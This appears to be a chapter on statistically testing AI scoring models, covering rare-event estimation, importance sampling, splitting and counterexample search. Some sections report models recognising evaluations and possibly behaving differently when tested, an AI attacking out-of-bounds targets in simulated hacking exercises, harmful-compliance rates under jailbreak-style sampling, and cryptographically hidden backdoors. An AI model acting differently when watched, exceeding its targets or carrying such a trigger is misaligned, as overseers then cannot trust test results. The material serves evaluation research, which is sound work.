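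Another approach is to measure coverage of the instructions. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) does this for programs that a language model has written from a prompt, measuring how many of the prompt's requirements the tests exercise. In one example, the prompt asks for the average of the whole numbers from n to m, rounded and converted to binary, or −1 if n is greater than m. A faulty program omits the −1 rule. Two ordinary tests run every line of this program, so code coverage is 100%, but neither tries an n greater than m.

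Tambon and colleagues find out which requirements a test covers by asking a language model whether the test follows from the prompt. They then increase the model's attention to one requirement at a time, and count that requirement as covered if the model becomes more confident that the test follows. Tests generated to raise this coverage found 49% and 57% of the faults in two sets of programming tasks, compared with 18% and 24% for tests generated to raise code coverage. A funder's scoring prompt also contains requirements, such as "Ignore the reputation of the university", and a tester could similarly check that each has at least one test.

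### Estimating the chance of something new

All these measures need a list of items, and some kinds of behaviour only become apparent during testing. Suppose 3,000 comparisons produce 40 violations, and the tester sorts them by the facts that cause the drop in score. One combination of facts accounts for 21 violations, another for 12, and seven combinations occur once each. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the probability that the next test will show a new kind of behaviour is

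number of kinds seen exactly once / number of tests = 7 / 3,000 ≈ 0.23%.

The 2,960 passes count as a single kind here. To see why the formula works, imagine shuffling the 3,000 tests and looking at the last one. It shows something new only if no other test shows the same kind of behaviour, and this is true of seven tests out of 3,000. The chance that the next test shows something new is almost the same. More formally, if kind i has probability pᵢ, the chance that test n + 1 shows a new kind is

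the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ over all kinds,

and the expected number of kinds seen once, divided by n, is the same sum with n − 1 in place of n.

Alan Turing devised the estimate during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Ecologists use it to judge how many of the animals in an area belong to species they have not yet caught. The computer scientist Marcel Böhme applied it to software testing in *STADS* (2018), which treats each test input as a captured animal and each kind of program behaviour as a species.

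The grant-scoring model's observed violation rate is 1.33%. If the tester could remove all nine known kinds of violation without changing anything else, the rate would fall to an estimated 0.23%, with a standard error of about 0.09 percentage points.

The estimate depends on how finely the tester sorts the results. If every different pair of texts counts as its own kind, all 3,000 kinds occur once and the estimate is 100%. If the only kinds are "pass" and "violation", neither occurs just once and the estimate is zero. The estimate is also zero after a run with no violations, although the next test could still fail, so the bound of 3/n is safer in that case. The formula assumes independent draws from an unchanging generator, so it does not apply to a search that uses earlier results to choose later tests.

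The estimate leaves out any kind of input that the generator can't produce. Such a kind has pᵢ = 0 and adds nothing to the sum, however common it is in real use. If every test application is in English, the estimate may fall to zero even though the model gets every Welsh application wrong.

### When test cases differ from real ones

Even if the generator can produce every kind of case, it may produce them in the wrong proportions. Suppose the model breaks the axiom in 0.1% of comparisons involving short applications and 2% of those involving long ones. If 5% of the test applications are long, the measured violation rate is about 0.2%. If 60% of real applications are long, the rate in use is about 1.2%. A tester who knows the real proportions can correct for this by weighting the two rates by those proportions, as long as the test includes enough applications of both lengths.

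Drawing the tests from real inputs avoids this problem. Asgari and colleagues did this with DistilBERT, a small language model, on three sets of texts whose sentiment it had to rate. They compared seven ways of choosing which texts to check by hand, and plain random sampling was often among the most accurate for estimating the model's performance on the whole set. Past inputs may still be a poor guide to future ones. For example, applicants who learn that a model scores their proposals may start tailoring them to the model.

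### Models that recognise tests

A language model may behave differently in a test than in use because its prompt can contain clues that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test based on 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to earlier models. OpenAI removed the last turn of each conversation and had GPT-6 Astra produce a new one with simulated tools. The model's written reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from several models.

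Recognition was much more common in tests by Apollo Research, an outside organisation that looked for deception and sabotage in six artificial environments. GPT-6 Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at a very high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, given this awareness and the short testing period.

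Suppose a model never breaks an axiom when it recognises a test, and that it recognises a share a of the test cases. If recognition has nothing to do with whether the model would otherwise have broken the axiom, a clean run of n tests gives a bound of 3/(n(1 − a)) on the violation rate in use. In the worst case, the model recognises exactly the cases in which it would otherwise have broken the axiom. The bound is then a + 3/n. With 3,000 passes, the system card's recognition rates would have these effects:

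| Share of tests recognised | Bound if recognition is unrelated to violations | Bound in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76% | 0.10% | 0.86% |
| 9.6% | 0.11% | 9.7% |
| 50.6% | 0.20% | 50.7% |

The worst case is plausible because prompts designed to tempt a model into breaking a rule often look artificial. More tests hardly improve the worst-case bound, which can never fall below a.

These rates come from coding tasks and simulated misconduct, so they may not apply to grant scoring. They may also be too low, since they count only awareness that a model puts into words. But recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had voiced awareness of being tested, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, close to the 53% for all tasks.

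Recognising a test might also make a model behave worse. The UK's AI Security Institute placed GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking exercises, where it sometimes attacked out-of-bounds targets. The model often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute could not tell how far this influenced its actions. A violation in a recognised test may therefore be weak evidence of how often violations occur in use. It still refutes an axiom meant to hold for every prompt, including test prompts.

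The grant-scoring test has the advantage that the model scores the two applications in separate calls, so neither call reveals that the tester is comparing them. A list of template sentences in random order might still look artificial. A tester can make the test less likely to be recognized by starting with real applications and adding a single sentence to each.

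## Rare violations: estimating them and searching for them

Even if test cases look exactly like real ones, a tester who draws them at random needs very many to measure a small violation rate. With n independent cases and a true rate r, the standard error of the measured rate, as a fraction of r, is

√((1 − r) / (n · r)) ≈ 1 / √(n · r).

A tester who samples n cases can expect to find n · r violations, where r is the violation rate. Estimating r with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 violations. If the rate is one in a million, the tester needs 100 million cases, which is 200 million calls to the model in a test of monotonicity, at two calls per case. Ruling out a rate that high takes only 3 million cases without a violation, but such a result gives no estimate of the rate itself.

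Wu and Hilton ran small language models on about 4.3 billion random inputs to get reference values for their experiments. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that even in a sample this large, an output with a probability of one in a billion turns up only about four times, which gives a relative standard error of about 48%.

Physicists and engineers have methods that need far fewer samples, and researchers have begun to apply them to language models. The right method depends on why the violations are rare.

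### Rare prompts and rare answers

The elicitation probability of a prompt is the probability that one answer to it shows the behaviour being tested for. The overall rate is the average of this probability over the generator's prompts. A rate of one in 10,000 could mean that one prompt in 10,000 always triggers the behaviour, or that every prompt triggers it in one answer out of 10,000. A tester who tries 10,000 different prompts once each can expect about one failure in either case. Trying a single prompt 10,000 times gives about one failure if every prompt has the same small risk, but almost certainly none if only a few prompts trigger the behaviour.

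Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five models that developers had trained to refuse them. They first generated one answer per request by always choosing the most likely next token, then randomly sampled 10,000 answers per request.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
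|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A classifier judged the answers, and a single false alarm among 10,000 answers is enough to count a request as failed. If false alarms were equally likely on every request, Olmo's 17.9% failure rate would mean that at most about one answer in 50,000 was a false alarm. But false alarms might cluster on certain requests or be more common for some models. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewordings of a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to another.

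In the grant-scoring test, a tester who can read the probabilities of all six scores does not need to sample answers, so only rare prompts remain a problem. If the model reasons before it scores, both rare prompts and rare answers matter.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws cases from a second distribution in which violations are common, and then corrects for the difference. If the generator draws case x with probability p(x) and the second distribution draws it with probability q(x), each violation counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. The average of these weights estimates the violation rate because

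r = Σ p(x) · V(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · V(x),

where V(x) is 1 if x is a violation and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a generator includes each possible fact with probability 0.1, and the model marks an application down for a pilot study only when six particular facts are all present. The violation rate is then 0.1⁶, or one in a million. A tester who suspects these six facts can include each of them with probability 0.9 instead. About 53% of the cases will then be violations, each weighted by (0.1/0.9)⁶, or 1/531,441. After 1,000 cases, the estimated violation rate will have a relative error of about 3%.

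The estimate is correct on average as long as the second distribution can produce every violation that the generator can, but a single estimate can still be far off. Suppose the model also has a second fault, which affects one application in 1,000 but only those with none of the six facts. The second distribution draws an application with none of these facts once in a million cases, so a sample of 1,000 cases will almost certainly miss the second fault, even though it is 1,000 times as common as the first. If the sample did include one of these violations, its weight would be 531,441 and the estimated violation rate would be about 531, although no rate can exceed 1.

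Most later work on language models builds on Wu and Hilton's experiments. They used models with one, two or four layers and inputs of 21 to 34 random tokens. The rare event was one particular token becoming the model's top prediction. They picked tokens for which the probability of this event was between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and allowed each method about 65,000 calls.

Both of their importance sampling methods favour inputs that raise the model's internal score for the target token. One treats each position in the input separately, which makes sampling easy but misses tokens that matter only in combination. The other takes a random walk through the inputs, replacing one token at a time, and aims for the distribution

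q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(s(x)/T),

where s(x) is the target token's score and T sets how strongly the walk favours high scores. Treating positions separately worked better on the one-layer model, and the random walk worked better on the other two, probably because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens.

Wu and Hilton also tried a method that doesn't need to find an input that triggers the event. It splits each of 65,536 samples of the model's internal activations into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This gives about 4.3 billion artificial samples, but they are realistic only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. The method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling.

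Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to the answers instead of the prompts. They keep the prompt fixed and draw answers from an altered version of the model that is more likely to comply. To build it, they subtract the model's average activations on safe examples from those on unsafe ones, and add the difference to its activations as it generates an answer. They then blend the altered model's token probabilities with the original's, so that every answer the original can give remains possible. Using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, they matched the estimates from 10,000 ordinary answers. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, a set of 500 ordinary answers would contain no harmful ones 95% of the time. The method requires access to the model's activations.

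### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It needs a score that measures how close each case is to a violation. If the thresholds L₁ < L₂ < … < L₆ lead up to a violation, then

r = P(score ≥ L₁) · P(score ≥ L₂ | score ≥ L₁) · … · P(score ≥ L₆ | score ≥ L₅).

A rate of one in a million becomes six steps of one in ten:

1. Draw 1,000 cases from the generator and score them.
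2. Keep the 100 cases with the highest scores, and make the lowest of these scores the next threshold.
3. Copy these cases until there are 1,000 again. Alter each copy at random, undoing any change that takes it below the threshold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least a tenth of the cases are violations.

The estimated violation rate is the share of violations in the final group, multiplied by 0.1 for each completed step. The random changes must preserve the generator's probabilities, or the copies will include too many cases that it rarely draws. If the altered copies were as good as independent draws, 1,000 cases per step would give a relative error of about 23%, and an error of 10% would take 32,400 cases in all, compared with 100 million for direct sampling. In practice, copies resemble the cases they came from, so the tester needs more changes per copy.

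The method relies on a score that rises gradually as inputs get closer to a violation. If a fault appears only when an application contains one exact phrase, all other applications get normal scores, which don't show how close each one is to containing the phrase.

Text is also hard to change in small steps, since replacing one word can have a large effect. Parulekar and Liu therefore alter the model's internal activations, which are numbers and can be changed gradually. Their score is the margin by which the target token is ahead of or behind the highest-scoring other token. They ran the method on Wu and Hilton's models, with the same target probabilities of 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. They acknowledge that the method may reach activations that no actual text produces.

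In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) alter a short list of random numbers and use a second language model's vocabulary to turn the list into a prompt. The method needs only the tested model's answers, so it also works on commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They scored answers by length, because extremely long answers waste computing power, and obtained estimates with as few as 200 prompts. Estimates from so few prompts are rough. For a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 100, splitting 200 prompts evenly between two steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10, gives a relative error of 42% even in ideal conditions, compared with 70% for direct sampling. Eshra and colleagues stress that their probabilities apply to these artificial prompts and do not estimate how often users would see the behaviour.

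### Why the best estimator depends on the cost of underestimating

To compare methods, researchers need a way to score their errors. Wu and Hilton used a loss that depends only on the ratio between the true rate r and the estimate e:

r/e − ln(r/e) − 1.

An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. An estimate of zero has infinite loss, and importance sampling often returns zero because it finds no input that triggers the event. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite losses by adjusting each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody has the true probabilities in practice, since those are what the method is supposed to estimate.

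They propose a loss that stays finite at zero and has an adjustable penalty for underestimates:

∫ (t − r)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, taken from t = r to t = e.

The small number ε keeps the result finite. With α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low receives about the same penalty as one ten times too high, and a larger α increases the penalty for underestimates.

The best method depended on α. With α = 1.5, splitting beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models, and roughly tied with Wu and Hilton's recombination method on the two-layer model. With α = 2, recombination beat splitting because recombination tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu conclude that someone auditing for catastrophic failures may prefer the method that overestimates, while someone who wants to avoid false alarms may prefer splitting. An auditor could also multiply the splitting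 estimates by a safety factor, but the factor would have to be large because these estimates are more scattered than those from recombination.

### Weighted ensembles of partial answers

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often one fixed prompt leads to a rare kind of answer. The original model generates all the text, but the method devotes more of the sampling budget to partial answers that seem likely to lead to that kind of answer.

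Suppose the tester starts 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and lets the model write a few tokens of each. The tester then sorts the partial answers into two groups, 98 that look ordinary and 2 that look as if they might lead to the rare event. The tester redraws 50 answers from each group, copying some and dropping others, and divides each group's total weight equally among its 50 answers. Each ordinary answer then has a weight of 0.98/50 = 0.0196, and each promising one 0.02/50 = 0.0004. The model continues all 100, and the tester regroups and redraws them several times before they are complete. The estimate is the total weight of the finished answers that show the event. If the tester groups and redraws only once, and five of the promising answers show the event but none of the ordinary ones do, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%.

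Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the tester forms the groups, though the grouping affects how much the estimate varies from run to run. In their first experiment, they searched a small model's continuations of a children's story for toxic ones. For one opening, about a million ordinary samples gave a reference probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. The table shows the results of 40 runs with 14,336 samples each.

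| How the partial answers were grouped | Average estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Efficiency compared with direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the model's activations, later by toxicity score | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.16 times |
| By toxicity score throughout | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.79 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.38 times |
| At random | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.18 times |

Only good grouping beats direct sampling, and it only halves the number of samples needed. The best average in the experiment was within 1% of the reference, but this was partly luck, because the reference is based on only about 13 toxic stories and has a relative error of about 28%. A single run is much less reliable than the averages suggest, because the standard deviation is larger than the probability being estimated.

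In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues estimated how often Llama 3.1 8B complied with harmful requests. With 1,024 samples, their errors on three requests were between 14% and 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for the method of Angell and colleagues. These events were not very rare. The model complied with one request 2.59% of the time, so 1,024 ordinary answers would contain about 27 harmful ones, enough to estimate that rate with a relative error of 19%.

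Weighted ensembles have the clearest advantage when the definition of the event changes after sampling. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold so that more stories counted, and reused the old samples. Two importance sampling methods underestimated the new probability by about 60%, because they had concentrated on the most toxic stories. The weighted ensembles were off by 1% to 14%. A tester who is unsure how large a drop in a grant score should count as a violation could therefore try several thresholds on the same samples.

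### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Each of the methods above has to produce the rare event. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead measure how likely each prompt in a small set is to elicit the behavior, then predict the highest such probability in a much larger set.

They convert each prompt's elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, the highest scores in many distributions follow a simple pattern:

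ln(share of prompts with a score of at least ψ) ≈ aψ + b, with a negative.

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. To predict the riskiest of 100,000 prompts, they find the ψ at which the share is 1 in 100,000 and convert it back into a probability. The pattern means that −ln p for the riskiest prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. With a factor of 0.8, for example:

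| Number of prompts | −ln p for the riskiest prompt | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 6.4 | 0.17% |
| 100,000 | 5.12 | 0.60% |

They tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions, using prompts that another model had written to elicit dangerous technical information. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to predict the maximum among 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

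The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of the predictions were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

A low maximum is not enough to make a model safe at scale. The probability that at least one of n answers shows the behaviour is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If 100,000 prompts each have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, this comes to 63%, although no single prompt is dangerous.

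The method assumes that the test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, but people who try to misuse a model will adapt their prompts to it. It also assumes that the ten highest scores already follow the line, and Jones and colleagues concede that the result is sensitive to which ten prompts score highest. They checked predictions only up to about three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. The method would also miss a separate fault that affects one prompt in 50,000, because a set of 1,000 prompts would probably contain no sign of it.

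### When the violation is a relation between two answers

All of these studies define the event by a single answer. None estimates the probability of a violation that only appears when two answers are compared, so the following adaptation to the grant-scoring test is untested reasoning.

Splitting seems the most natural choice, with the gap between the two scores as the quantity to push on:

G(F, m) = average score without the merit − average score with it.

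A positive gap violates the version of the axiom that compares averages. A merit usually raises the score, so most gaps should be negative, and the thresholds would climb from negative values to zero. To alter a copy, the tester makes the same change to a fact in both versions of the application, so that they still differ only in the merit. With ten changes per copy at each step, six steps that each keep one in ten take about 51,000 comparisons, or 102,000 calls instead of 200 million.

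This works best if the tester can compute the average from the probabilities of the six scores. If the model returns one whole number, most gaps will be exactly zero, so the tester can't tell which pairs are closer to a violation.

For stochastic dominance, the tester can use the largest drop in the probability of reaching any cut-off. This drop will often be close to zero, because nearly every application may reach a score of 2 with or without the merit. Tiny differences would then decide the result, so the tester should set a minimum drop, such as five percentage points. For circular preferences, the tester can use the smallest of P(A, B), P(B, C) and P(C, A), because the choices form a circle when all three exceed one half.

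A search guided by the gap also leads to bad test pairs. Suppose one generated pair in 1,000 contains a merit that isn't a merit in that application, and real violations occur in one pair in a million. If the model responds sensibly to the bad pairs, they will make up about 99.9% of the final group. The tester has to remove such combinations from the generator before searching, because the size of the gap can't be used to tell them from real violations.

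Randomness in the model's answers can also mislead splitting. Suppose the tester estimates each gap from five runs with the merit and five without, and the scores vary as much as in the earlier examples. Even if the merit has no effect in any pair, the top tenth will show drops of about 0.4 or more. Splitting would keep these pairs as progress toward a violation, although their drops are due to chance. Scoring them again with fresh runs would expose most of them, but it would require many more calls.

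Importance sampling over the answers can be adapted too. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) favours unusual answers by multiplying each answer's probability by e^(−λφ), where φ is a score of the whole answer and λ sets the strength. For two answers with scores X (without the merit) and Y (with it), the tester could multiply the pair's probability by e^(λ(X − Y)). This equals e^(λX) · e^(−λY), so the tester can sample the answers separately, favouring high scores for the first and low scores for the second. The weight of a pair is then the product of the two answers' weights, and a poor choice of sampling distribution for either answer spoils the estimate.

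The result would be the probability that one application loses, say, two points in a single pair of runs. Noise can cause the same drop, so the tester would have to compare this probability with the probability for a null pair, in which both applications are identical.

### Searching for a counterexample

Someone who only wants to refute an axiom needs one counterexample and no probabilities. They are free to look wherever violations seem likely.

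Adaptive random testing spreads the test cases out, on the assumption that failures occur in clusters. Sharma and Wehrheim's test cases are pairs of inputs, so they defined the distance between two cases as half the difference between the pairs' lengths plus half the distance between their midpoints. In the loan example, one pair might raise the contract from 9 to 10 and another from 9 to 13, with everything else equal. The lengths are 1 and 4 and the midpoints 9.5 and 11, so the distance is 1.5 + 0.75 = 2.25. The program starts with some random pairs. In each round, it generates a pool of candidate pairs and adds the one that is farthest from its nearest earlier pair.

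Their second method, *verification-based testing*, replaces the unknown model with a simpler one that a program can analyse completely:

1. Ask the model for its predictions on random inputs, and train a decision tree to imitate them.
2. Translate the tree into a logical formula, and have a solver look for two inputs that satisfy the axiom's condition but get predictions in the wrong order.
3. Try the pair on the real model. If the model also gets the order wrong, the pair is a counterexample.
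4. Ask the solver for further pairs that differ from the first. If the real model passes them all, add its answers to the training data, train a better tree and start again.

On the loan tree described earlier, the solver finds the violation in contract length. If the solver had proved that the tree was monotone, the model might still not be, because the tree is only an approximation of it.

Verification-based testing, a directed search, found violations in the most models in the comparison reported earlier, 68 out of 90. Some of the other 22 may have had none, since Sharma and Wehrheim included learning algorithms designed to respect monotonicity. A tester could apply the method to grant scoring by training the tree on which of the 20 topics' sentences each application contains, but the tree would then miss any fault that depends on wording or order.

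A tester can also search among rules instead of inputs. Hyun, Ali and Babar (2025), in *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing*, use search to choose metamorphic relations for language models. Relations chosen because they produce many failures will have a higher failure rate than relations in general, and bad relations may be among the first chosen.

The share of successful attempts in a search is not a violation rate. A search may find 300 counterexamples in 1,000 attempts even though the generator would produce a counterexample in only one of a million cases. Jones and colleagues make the same point about optimising prompts, which can find failures too rare ever to occur in use.

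A search gives a lower limit on the violation rate, because the rate is at least the probability that the generator draws one of the counterexamples found. This limit is usually tiny. For example, the grant-scoring generator draws any particular merit and list of ten other facts about once in 36 billion cases. Shrinking a counterexample helps more, because if two facts seem to cause the violation, the tester can generate many applications with those two facts, measure how often the model fails on them, and multiply that failure rate by the share of all cases that contain both.

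A failed search doesn't by itself give an upper bound on the violation rate. The 3/n bound requires cases drawn independently from the generator, and a directed search chooses its cases differently. If the tester began with 3,000 random cases and found no violations, as could happen in adaptive random testing, those cases still give a bound of 0.1%, but a million further directed attempts don't lower it. Those attempts are evidence against a violation only to the extent that the search would have found one. A tester can check this by planting faults in a copy of the model and counting how many the search finds, much as one would check a judge.

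Wu and Hilton observe that a search can also be used for estimation, through importance sampling, if the tester knows the probability with which it produces each case, because the tester can use those probabilities to compute the weights. They also describe a case in which estimation is easy but search is infeasible. The model in this case outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, and the hash is a 256-bit string that looks random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the hash as random gives a good estimate of that output's probability, one in 2²⁵⁶.

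### Faults that no feasible search can find

A malicious trainer can use cryptography to hide a fault in a model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that such a trainer can add a backdoor to any machine learning model, meaning behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. Their construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but a program can check without the key.

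In grant scoring, this could be a model that obeys monotonicity on every ordinary application but lowers the score for a merit when the text carries a valid hidden signature. This model violates the axiom, but a tester who can only submit applications would have to forge a signature to find a counterexample. Splitting doesn't help, because an almost correct signature has no more effect than none. An estimated violation rate near zero would be correct, since the generator would almost never draw a signed application, but the holder of the key could still cause a violation at any time.

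Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, for one family of learning algorithms that rely on randomly chosen features, the backdoor remains undetectable even if the tester has the complete model and its training data. The trainer only needs to tamper with the random numbers, and can otherwise follow the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data.

Both results depend on standard cryptographic assumptions, roughly that no feasible computation can solve certain problems. They also require a trainer who plants the behaviour deliberately, so they don't show that accidental faults are equally well hidden.
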